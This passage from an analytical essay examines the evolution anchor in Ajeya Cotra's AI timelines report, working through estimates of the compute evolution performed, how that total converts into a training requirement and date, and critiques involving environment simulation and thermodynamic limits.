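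A different method gives a similar total. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that animals have accumulated between 1 × 10^32 and 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron living for one year. The low figure multiplies the post's lowest estimate of today's neurons by the 470 million years since insects appeared. The high figure starts 540 million years ago and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals. At Cotra's estimate of about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for a worm, the total is between 1 × 10^41 and 7 × 10^41 FLOP. At the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, it is between 3 × 10^43 and 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The agreement is therefore good evidence about the number of neurons, but not about how much each one computes.

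Cotra's estimate roughly matches Shulman and Bostrom's lowest total, partly by luck. They counted about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra's worms have, but assumed far fewer FLOP/s for each one. Their neuron count was probably too high, because most of the animals they treated as fruit flies are mites and springtails, and a springtail may have only about 5,800 neurons.

### Counting only the line that led to humans

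Most of the animals in Cotra's sum were not our ancestors, although she calls them that. Nematodes and humans have been on separate branches for hundreds of millions of years, and she counts the computation on both. Epoch AI illustrates this with a tree of life where the evolution anchor covers every branch that has neurons. The lifetime anchor would be far too small to see on it.

The narrowest alternative counts only a single line of descent, from the first animal with neurons to a person alive today. Even if every ancestor in that line had a modern human brain, 1.9 × 10^16 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s would come to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, five billion times less than Cotra's total. This figure greatly overestimates the early ancestors' computation, but it leaves out most of what natural selection did, because selection depends on how animals fare relative to one another, including those that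 died without offspring.

A more sensible narrow count would include every member of the ancestral population at each time. Nobody knows how large that population was, but suppose it was always a billion animals with brains like a zebrafish's. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, each brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the population would perform 5 × 10^34 FLOP, about two million times less than Cotra's total.

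Widening the count to all vertebrates removes the reduction. Vertebrates account for between 1.5 and 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years in the Eukaryote Writes Blog estimate, only about a tenth of the total. But with 1,000 synapses per neuron, that still comes to between 5 × 10^41 and 2 × 10^42 FLOP, which is more than Cotra's total for all animals, so leaving out worms altogether would not necessarily make the estimate smaller.

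Critics object that the computation done by worms has little to do with human intelligence, which is hard to dispute for worms of the last 500 million years. Researchers who already knew which branch led to humans could skip the others and use perhaps six orders of magnitude less compute. Counting every branch is still reasonable for an upper bound, because researchers who had to find the right one themselves could not skip the rest.

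## Turning the total into a training requirement, a weight and a date

Estimating AI training requirements from the computation done by animals requires a premise that connects the two. Cotra's premise is that the architectures and training methods people design are about as efficient as natural selection. If so, training a transformative model with the methods of 2020 would take roughly as much computation as evolution did, 10^41 FLOP.

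Cotra suggests that a training run of that size could produce a model that performs 10^18 FLOP per second of experience, a thousand times her estimate for a human brain, and has about 10^18 parameters. In her formula for the neural network anchors, a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or 4 × 10^17 for this model. Training then takes 10^41 FLOP if the effective horizon is a little under three days. The same compute could instead train a smaller model on far more data, or a model that grows during training, as animal brains did over evolutionary history.

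### An estimate or a ceiling

Forecasters can take 10^41 as an estimate of what training will need, or as a ceiling that training probably won't exceed. Cotra uses it as an estimate in her evolution anchor. She wrote that the requirement will "resemble" evolution's computation, and she centred the anchor's probability distribution on 10^41, so half the probability lies above that figure. She combined her uncertainty about the inputs with her uncertainty about how human-designed architectures compare with brains. She then multiplied by a factor with a median of one and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed to give a long tail towards training runs that need less compute.

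Many of her readers used the figure as a ceiling instead. Ahuja and Schmidt call the total a soft upper bound, on the premise that human methods are "at least as efficient" as natural selection. Karnofsky reads the evolution analysis in much the same way when he describes it as very conservative. The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* treats 10^41 as Cotra's chosen upper bound and criticises it.

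Cotra does make a claim about a ceiling, but it is separate from the anchor. She puts 90 percent on the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, being enough. Her probability that 10^41 or less would be enough is at most 85 percent, because she reserves 10 percent for all six anchors being too low, and another 5 percent falls in the half of the evolution anchor's distribution that lies above 10^41.

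Treating 10^41 as an estimate adds probability around that figure and makes the forecast later, while treating it as a ceiling removes the probability above it and makes the forecast earlier. If Cotra had cut her distribution off at 10^41 and rescaled the rest, her chance of transformative AI by 2100 would have risen from 78 percent to about 92 percent, and her median would have been roughly five years earlier.

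A reader who regards 10^41 as an upper bound shouldn't also give it a weight as one of the estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor an upper bound and observe that giving it more weight lengthens timelines. That is true of Cotra's model, but it would be strange to expect AI later because of greater confidence in an upper bound.

Cotra left the estimate at evolution's full total, which is a little odd because she thought researchers could improve on natural selection. She had adjusted the lifetime anchor, raising it by a factor of a thousand to allow for the inefficiency of machine learning. She explained the difference partly by saying that she had spent the least time on the evolution anchor. Her count might also be too low, because it leaves out the precursors of neurons, and because simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more compute than simulating their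 nerves. Leaving the median alone felt to her like an "easy fudge" to make up for this.

Her other reason was that moving the evolution anchor down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor of 10^38, which makes little sense for a hypothesis in which training methods are worse than the ones researchers already use. The fudge is defensible in a rough forecast, but it assumes that an unknown saving in compute and an unknown increase cancel out.

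### Why natural selection looks wasteful

Mutations change a genome at random, and most of them do nothing useful. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the model's error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. Each step of GPT-3's training did this for all 175 billion of its parameters.

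Feedback from natural selection is also sparse. An animal may live for months or years, but its life yields roughly one number, its count of surviving offspring, which depends on luck as well as genes. Cotra thinks selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each one provided feedback on a prediction. That is hundreds or thousands of times the number of generations, although the comparison is loose because each generation tested a whole population.

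Selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, not intelligence in particular, and Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this often works against big brains. Population sizes also depend on things unrelated to intelligence, such as how much room and food nematodes have, and Cotra thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would use. She also thinks researchers could design artificial environments that test for the abilities they want with much less noise.

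Her most concrete evidence is AlphaStar, whose training took less computation than evolution performed in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. Instead, it played StarCraft at grandmaster level. Machines had also made substantial progress in object recognition and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution used, even though animals were under strong selection pressure to be good at both.

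All this makes some saving likely, but we can't infer from it how large the saving is or whether it extends to every ability. A transformative model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person does, and in 2020 Cotra thought models had not yet clearly shown this ability. A training method could be a million times more efficient than natural selection at producing vision and still fail to produce fast learning. Gradient descent can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, which Cotra lists as one way all her anchors could be too low.

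Gradient descent also needs a task on which somebody can measure the error. For animals, staying alive was the task, and nobody had to design it. Karnofsky warns that it may be prohibitively difficult to set up training so that an AI gets a huge number of tries at something like scientific research. In that case, using feedback more efficiently won't help much, because there is too little of it.

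People don't outdo nature by default, either. A brief investigation by Christiano, which Cotra cites, found that human-made artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. This is weak evidence against the premise, since it concerns manufacturing costs rather than how much search was needed to find the design.

Cotra also supports her 90 percent by arguing that experts who doubt machine learning have rarely considered a training run this large. It would be almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond anything affordable in 2020, so someone could be very pessimistic about AI in practice and still accept that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. This is a fair answer to an appeal to expert opinion, but it only removes an objection. The case for 10^41 being enough still depends mostly on natural selection having been wasteful.

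### The 10 percent weight

Cotra put 90 percent on the evolution anchor's computation being enough, and 80 percent on the long-horizon anchor's smaller amount being enough. The evolution anchor's weight is the difference, 10 percent. That is her probability that evolution's computation would be enough but the long-horizon anchor's would not. Her confidence that a project with evolution's computation would succeed is much higher.

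The evolution anchor's weight is a remainder, so it can change a lot when the numbers behind it change. Cotra could see how someone might put only about a third, instead of 80 percent, on the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute. If that person kept her 90 percent for the evolution anchor or anything below it, the evolution anchor's own weight would rise to about 57 percent. She also thought it defensible to put 25 percent on all the anchors being too low. That would leave 75 percent for the six anchors together, so her 80 percent would have to fall below 75 before the evolution anchor could have any weight.

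The evolution anchor's 10 percent weight has a modest effect on her forecast. The anchor gives about even odds of transformative AI by 2100, so it contributes about 5 of the 78 percentage points in her forecast for that year, and very little to her forecast for 2050. She reserved another 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. She assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century, so her forecast for 2100 could not have exceeded 90 percent, however fast compute grew.

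Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, cuts the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent because, in Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. He also cuts the genome anchor's weight from 10 percent to 1 percent, and spreads the 16 percentage points freed by the two cuts among the other four anchors. His adapted model gives a median of 2036 for when enough compute will be available, 16 years earlier than Cotra's.

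Most of that change comes from other assumptions in the model. Hobbhahn assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra assumes 2 to 3.5. His typical transformative model also needs only about a third of the human brain's computing power, compared with ten times the brain's in hers. By a rough calculation, cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent and spreading the difference across the anchors that require less compute would move her median only two or three years earlier, so objections to her date are better aimed at her assumptions about algorithms.

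David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to Cotra's taking a weighted average of six conflicting distributions. He argued that the six are all measurements of the same quantity, and that Bayesian reasoning combines uncertain measurements by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor's estimate is centered on 10^31 FLOP and another's on 10^41, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging them gives a distribution with two peaks and very little probability near 10^36. Multiplying them gives a single peak at 10^36, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude, even though that figure is unlikely under either anchor.

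Multiplying two distributions is right when both describe evidence about one number, such as two thermometer readings of the same temperature. Cotra's anchors are closer to rival theories. If feedback every few seconds is enough to train a transformative model, the computation done by worms during evolution is no further evidence about how much compute training requires. A weighted average is the right method for theories that can't all be true, whereas Roodman's version would produce a confident forecast that is inconsistent with every one of them.

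His constructive suggestion, a single model with two levels of training, is better. A network learns at one level, as an animal does while it grows up, and researchers search among network designs at the other, as evolution searched among brain designs. This model would treat evolution and a single lifetime as parts of one process, and forecasters would have to estimate how many designs researchers need to try. Cotra's evolution anchor covers this search only by assuming that the whole process takes as much compute as it did in nature.

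### From a requirement to a date

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from there, which is about how fast training compute has been growing even without better algorithms. The number of years until a project has 10^41 FLOP is then

log(10^41 / (3 × 10^23)) / log(3.6) ≈ 17.5 / 0.556 ≈ 31.5

This gives a date of 2051, assuming that growth continues at the same rate for three decades and that somebody pays for the training run. If hardware and algorithms improved only as fast as Cotra assumed, the run in 2051 would cost about $3 quadrillion, or 35 times world output in 2020.

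Cotra's forecast avoids such results because she limited each source of growth. In its guide, Epoch AI describes the limits on prices and spending and notes that the limit on algorithms differs between anchors. The figures for the evolution anchor are below.

| Source of growth | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | a millionfold gain |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 2 years | a 100,000-fold gain |
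| Spending on the largest training run | doubles every 2 years from 2025 | 1% of the largest country's GDP |

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress started from work by Hernandez and Brown, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. They found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on an image-recognition benchmark but have no benchmark for transforming the economy. She gave the evolution anchor the most room for improvement, reasoning that anchors that already assume very little computation have less of it to save, according to a passage quoted by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

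To work out a date with these limits, we need a few more numbers. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so at Cotra's rate it would buy 4 × 10^17 by 2025, when her forecast period begins. The largest economy, the United States, produced about $21 trillion in 2020, and we can suppose that it grows by 3 percent a year. We can also suppose that the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion. Spending then reaches its limit in about 2042, algorithms in 2053 and prices in 2075. After that the budget grows only as fast as the economy. By 2100 it is

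$2.2 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar × 10^5 ≈ 9 × 10^40 FLOP

This is just short of 10^41, which the budget reaches in about 2104. That date fits well with the roughly even odds by 2100 that Karnofsky reports for the evolution anchor. Together, the limits and slower growth rates make the date about half a century later.

The next table separates their effects.

| Assumptions | Year in which 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable |
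|---|---|
| 3.6-fold growth a year, no limits | 2051 |
| Cotra's growth rates, no limits | 2057 |
| All limits except the one on spending | 2060 |
| All limits except the one on algorithms | 2065 |
| All limits except the one on prices | 2078 |
| All limits | 2104 |

Cotra's slower growth rates account for only six years of the delay. Removing the limit on spending brings the date forward the most, but is also the hardest change to justify, because a project that reached 10^41 FLOP in 2060 would spend over $160 trillion, more than twice what the American economy would produce that year. The limit on algorithms is much easier to dispute, because nothing in computer science fixes it at five orders of magnitude. Raising that limit alone would bring the date back to the 2060s.

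The limit on prices may be too strict or too generous. In the passages that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote, Cotra says she would bet that FLOP per dollar will eventually exceed it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, through something like optical computing. But a commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. On that trend, a factory that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that factories have also become more productive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady.

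These limits make the date very sensitive to errors in the total. With steady growth at Cotra's rates, a tenfold error in the evolution estimate moves the date by less than two and a half years, but with the limits, 10^40 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2070 and 10^42 not until the 2180s. The nervous-system count alone is uncertain by nearly two orders of magnitude in either direction, so the model can't really be used to tell whether the date falls in the second half of this century or there is no date at all.

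*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 post, makes the related complaint that Cotra's combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Its author thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away before reading the report, and still thought so afterwards.

A spread of more than 20 orders of magnitude matters less when compute is growing exponentially. At Cotra's rates and without limits, effective compute would grow by 20 orders of magnitude in about 47 years. Her model can therefore be useful for the anchors with lower compute requirements, which become affordable while growth is still fast. The spread is a much bigger problem for the evolution anchor, because its requirement lies just where the budget stops growing.

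The post's main objection is that Cotra used single figures for how fast computing prices, algorithms and spending would change, so the final forecast leaves out her uncertainty about them. Including that uncertainty would widen the forecast. The author also expected later dates, mainly because computing prices had recently been halving about every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. One reply pointed out that extra uncertainty also raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030.

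The slower price trend would delay 10^40 FLOP from about 2070 to 2086. It would not change the budget in 2100, since prices would still reach their limit in the mid-2090s. But Cotra also published more conservative assumptions, and the post says that under those the budget does not get very close to evolution's total this century. The post cites Karnofsky's claim that the evolution anchor would probably become affordable by 2100 as an example of an inaccurate conclusion drawn from Cotra's report.

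Cotra acknowledged that little work had gone into the budget. She called her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, and said she had thought less about algorithms than about the model's other three main components. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, about prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar and the institute found that putting the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, without changing her training requirements, lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 78 percent to 60 percent.

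## Checking the total for the environment, bodies and energy it leaves out

The total of 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to their environment, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that environment too. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. Sempere believed that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, so it mattered how much compute a rerun would actually take.

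Cotra's formula for training compute has no term for the environment. She expected running the model to take far more computation than running its surroundings. This is clearly right for a model that learns from text or video, since supplying the data takes very little computation. She was less sure about agents that learn in rich simulated worlds. As far as she knew, programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason why the games' computation would have to grow faster than the players'. A commenter on Sempere's post found leaving out the environment reasonable for anchors that assume training much like today's, but harder to justify for the evolution anchor.

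The objection affects people who treat 10^41 as a ceiling because they expect a rerun of evolution to succeed. It doesn't affect Cotra's premise about the efficiency of human methods, since one can accept that premise without planning a rerun. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that what evolution used differs from what engineers would need to repeat it, and that critics of the anchor don't explicitly separate the two.

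### The cost of a simulated world

The extra computation is a simple product:

extra FLOP = seconds of evolution × number of simulations × FLOP/s for each

Sempere estimated that running the game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s by adding the peak speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or one 20-trillionth of Cotra's total.

Simulating the weather also takes little compute. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied a supercomputer's peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s by the whole period of 10^16 seconds, which gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They acknowledge that this is too high, because the machine simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, simulating the whole period would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as for Minecraft.

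These worlds take little compute to simulate because hardly anything could live in them. One copy of Minecraft simulates the surroundings of one player, and a global weather model divides the air into cells kilometres wide that contain no food or shelter.

One commenter asked how detailed a simulated environment could be before it significantly raised the total. Nervous systems account for 10^25 FLOP/s, so an environment that needed half as much compute would hardly matter. That much could give every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface 10^12 FLOP/s, which the commenter took to be the speed of a high-end graphics card. Or it could provide 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each of ten billion human-sized animals, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

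The table compares these cases with some more demanding ones. The last two rows use the commenter's figure of 10^11 FLOP/s for a modest graphics card.

| What the computer simulates | Extra rate (FLOP/s) | Extra total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-grade world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Weather, on a modern £1.2 billion supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
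| Detailed surroundings for ten billion large animals | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
| A modest graphics card for each of 10^15 fish | 10^26 | 10^42 |
| A modest graphics card for each of 10^21 worms | 10^32 | 10^48 |

The answer depends on how detailed the simulation has to be and how many animals need one. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, suggested treating an extra 10 percent as within the model's precision, an extra 100 percent as concerning, a factor of 10 as a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 as a disaster. The cases in the table range from no error to a factor of 10^7.

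The commenter didn't think the worms mattered much. But if they matter too little for the total to include simulating their environment, it is hard to see why it should include their neurons. Simulating that environment may not take a graphics card, because *C. elegans* has no eyes and finds its way mostly by chemicals, touch and temperature. If it took 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, as much as the nervous system, the total would double. At 10^5 FLOP/s, the total would be eleven times as high. Nobody has shown which figure is closer for a worm in soil.

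The commenter also suggested using a smaller planet and concentrating computing power where the animals are, and wouldn't have been surprised if other shortcuts in simulating evolution saved six orders of magnitude. Sempere had doubts about the grid of squares, because things would keep crossing the boundaries, and worried that concentrating computing power would make it hard to keep the world consistent. Someone else suggested that the equivalent of evolution might be an AI playing fairly simple games for a very long time. AlphaGo gives this some support, because it improved by playing against itself, and copies of an agent can make a simple world quite demanding. Another reader thought copies were a poor substitute for a world of different species evolving in response to one another.

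Cotra's forecast lets algorithms for the evolution anchor become 100,000 times as efficient, which would cut the neural part from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36 actual operations. But her rate of progress comes from machine learning, and one commenter doubted that it applies to simulating an environment. If environment simulation became no more efficient, the surroundings of the ten billion large animals would still take 5 × 10^40 operations, or 50,000 times as many as the neurons. That is too pessimistic, because simulation software does improve, but an environment that adds only 50% to the neural total at 2020 efficiency could still end up taking most of the computation.

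Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations. A world only as detailed as human senses can perceive would leave out microbes, which greatly influenced human evolution. They also came to think that the exercise defeated the purpose of the anchor, which is supposed to rest on what evolution did rather than on guesses about what would have been enough.

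Sempere thought most readers should change their views by 0.1 to 10 percent. That seems about right for anyone who gives the evolution anchor a tenth of the weight, but it is too little for someone who expects transformative AI this century mainly because a rerun of evolution would become affordable.

### Simulating the molecules

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues against singling out neurons. Counting neural computation makes sense for the lifetime anchor because a brain's activity over a lifetime makes that brain more capable. Natural selection changes DNA instead, and an animal's genes don't pass on what it has learned. Its neurons affect evolution only by helping it survive and breed, and the same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. The post concludes that an upper bound should cover everything, down to the molecules.

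The estimate starts with 10^28 atoms in a person, multiplies by 10^10 people, and then by another 10^6 for other life and the environment. If each atom takes one FLOP per second,

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post itself gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, which don't follow from its own inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt correct the total to 10^60.

The factor of a million is a plausible guess. It brings the simulated matter to about 7 × 10^17 kilograms, which is more than enough for all living things and about a seventh of the mass of the atmosphere. But one FLOP per atom per second is far too low. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance about 10^-15 seconds per step, so even one FLOP per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP.

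The author is right that selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, which makes neural computation a somewhat arbitrary measure of what evolution did. But that doesn't mean a rerun has to simulate molecules. It has to predict roughly which animals leave more offspring, and for a fish, a cruder model of swimming, seeing and eating might be enough. The author treats the molecular level as an assumption and sees little reason to expect anyone to reach the bound, because researchers can study human brains. A ceiling of 10^60 FLOP is probably safer than 10^41, but it is so high that it barely constrains a forecast.

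### Bodies, and a space of brains to search

Jennifer Lin shared a 2022 critique of Cotra's report in *a review of the bio anchors report*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, a set of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. Lin thought the simulation could take up a significant part of the total computation, but she didn't expect it to be a technological obstacle, given how good virtual reality already was.

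Giving every simulated animal the same simple body could save computation. But the body limits what an agent can sense and do, as Wang (2025) points out in discussing the joint design of bodies and controllers. If designers choose a body without considering how the agent will control it, the controller has to compensate for the mismatch. Natural selection changed brains and bodies together, so fixing the bodies might make a good brain harder to find, though nobody has estimated by how much.

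Lin's point about brain designs is a stronger objection to treating the estimate as a ceiling. Genes and chemistry determined which brains could develop, so natural selection never needed a list of possible ones, but programmers would have to decide which designs the search may try. They could exclude every design that works, in which case no amount of computation would help, or allow so many that the search might never finish.

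According to Lin, the designs evolution explored seem much more varied than the algorithms of 2020, in ways nobody knows how to specify. Brains have complicated wiring that carries signals backwards as well as forwards and changes during an animal's life. The rules for how a brain's state changes from moment to moment also seem more complicated than those of an artificial network.

Lin suggested that if someone could specify the set of designs, the compute needed to try every one in turn would be an upper bound. That bound would be far too large to be useful. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* allow 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way connections. If each is either present or absent, there are 2^90,902 possible wirings, or about 10^27,000. A useful bound would have to assume a vastly better search, and it is hard to say how much better without knowing what the designs are.

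*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) explains that the fewer assumptions designers make to narrow what a simulation can produce, the more possibilities they have to search and the more computation they need. A molecular simulation needs no list of brain designs, because the simulated physics would produce them, but it might take 10^60 FLOP or far more. A search among neural networks might take 10^41 FLOP or less, but its designers have to guess in advance what kind of network to include, and without that guess they wouldn't know what to run.

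A commenter disagreed with Lin about how likely this is to matter. In the commenter's summary, Lin gave about a 50 percent chance that the brain has some crucial design feature that current algorithms lack and that an imitation of evolution would miss, perhaps even with 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's figure was about 10 percent, and the commenter thought 5 percent was generous. Lin accepted this description and replied that the uncertainty could dominate the debate about timelines, since people who expect a large missing ingredient will hardly be moved by Cotra's calculation. She is right, because a count of the FLOP that nervous systems performed doesn't give the probability that a project with the same amount of computation would succeed.

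Another commenter thought Lin was asking for too much, because the first transformative model will probably not resemble a brain, so the search only has to include something with similar abilities. This is a good defense of the forecast, but accepting it means giving up the best reason to expect a rerun to work, which is that the same search has already worked once.

Some estimates avoid most of evolution by starting late. Shulman and Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), mention the number of generations and the size of populations as one way to gauge how much searching evolution did. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives ranges for several histories of this kind:

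- 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals, for recent human history, at 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP
- 100,000 generations of a million individuals, for all of *Homo sapiens*, at 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP
- a million generations of a billion individuals, for mammals, at 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP

These ranges correspond to between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP per individual. In the first case, 10^7 individuals at 10^24 FLOP each need 10^31 FLOP in total. The low figure of 10^24 FLOP is the computation for one human upbringing, which is a high estimate for a mouse. But a rerun that starts with the first *Homo sapiens* needs a working *Homo sapiens* brain, so it saves computation by assuming that most of the design problem is already solved.

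### A limit from energy

Computation takes energy, and the energy available to life on Earth is finite. This gives a check on Cotra's total that doesn't require counting worms. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM found the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, a result that Centauri Dreams discusses as a limit on the growth of computing:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. This minimum applies to operations that destroy information, but not to operations that can be run backwards. If a computer adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, the original numbers can't be recovered from the result, so the computer must release some heat.

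Carlsmith used this principle to set an upper limit on how much a single brain can compute. Ege Erdil applied it to the whole planet, and Ahuja and Schmidt report the steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, that much energy could erase 10^47 bits. Erdil then made four deductions.

| Step | Change in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
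| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | −2 to −3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum | −4 to −5 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | −2 to −3 |
| The Earth's surface is at 300 K, not 3 K | −2 |
| All four | −10 to −13 |

This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 over a billion years. Erdil settled on 10^36 a year and a total of 10^45, somewhat above the middle of the range.

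The inputs are fairly sound. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre to the Earth's disc, and the planet absorbs about 70 percent of it, or 3.8 × 10^24 joules a year. Ahuja and Schmidt correctly use this absorbed sunlight as the budget, but they describe it as the difference between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it radiates, which is close to zero.

*ai timelines on the precipice* calculates the number of erasures per FLOP from the circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers. The circuit has one half adder, at 6 basic operations, and 31 full adders, at 13 each, for a total of 409. Floating-point addition also has to line up the two numbers first, so 409 is probably a little low, but it is well inside Erdil's range.

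The brain provides a test of the next deduction. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, about seven million times the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy for erasing one bit. This falls within the factor of one million to 100 million that Erdil's first two deductions together allow for. Computers are also very far from the Landauer limit, Anders Sandberg told Clearer Thinking.

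Photosynthesis stores roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so an estimate meant to cover living things should deduct at least three orders of magnitude for energy that plays no part in evolution. Animals with neurons get only a small part of the stored energy. Erdil's total is unsurprisingly 10,000 times higher than Cotra's, since it can include a great deal of activity outside nervous systems. Cotra's figure passes this test, but the test is too loose to detect a thousandfold error.

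The 10^45 figure is also not a physical limit, because it depends on Erdil's guess about how wasteful living things are. The strict limit is about 10^54 bit erasures, which assumes that all the absorbed sunlight is used perfectly at 300 K for a billion years. Replacing Cotra's figure with Erdil's would still have a large effect on the forecast, because under Cotra's limits on prices, algorithms and spending, 10^45 FLOP would not become affordable until the 2410s. Erdil also worried that evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky, which would be a separate reason to raise the requirement.

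### Lower figures from human efficiency

Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could improve on Erdil's estimate by using the efficiency of a real computing system instead of the theoretical minimum. They worked on the project part-time for two months in 2023 and later published it as an unpolished draft. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP. One version counts the energy in all the food a person eats, and the other counts only the energy the brain uses. They reasoned that the result should be an upper bound, because a person gets more computation from a joule of energy than is done with the average joule of sunlight, most of which does no computing.

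Their results are below, rounded to one figure.

| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Efficiency of the human brain | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |

For readers who accept the method, Ahuja and Schmidt suggest lowering the upper bound from 10^41 to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Under Cotra's limits, this fivefold reduction would move the date when evolution's computation becomes affordable from about 2104 to 2073.

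The new upper bounds are much less secure than they look. A billion years of absorbed sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. That is enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, or 4 × 10^46 at the body's efficiency, with a person running on about 100 watts. The comparison between people and the average joule supports bounds of that size. Getting down to 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 requires cutting the total by a further factor of two or three million, by assuming that very little of the energy was available for computation, that each FLOP took much more energy, or both. The result is an upper bound only if those assumptions are extreme.

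Both upper bounds may be too low. Suppose that plants store a thousandth of the sunlight, animals get a tenth of what plants store, and nervous systems use 2 percent of what animals get. Nervous systems would then receive two millionths of the sunlight, enough for 4 × 10^41 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. These shares are rough guesses, but none is outlandish. The result is several times higher than either upper bound and close to Cotra's total.

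The best guesses are harder still to believe. Spread over a billion years, 9 × 10^37 FLOP is less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so all the nervous systems on Earth would have averaged less computation than three million human brains. The guess based on the whole body allows for only about 600,000 brains. If each fish has as many neurons as a zebrafish, with 1,000 synapses per neuron, today's fish alone do almost 2,000 times as much computation as the higher guess allows. The number of fish is uncertain, but probably not by a factor of 2,000.

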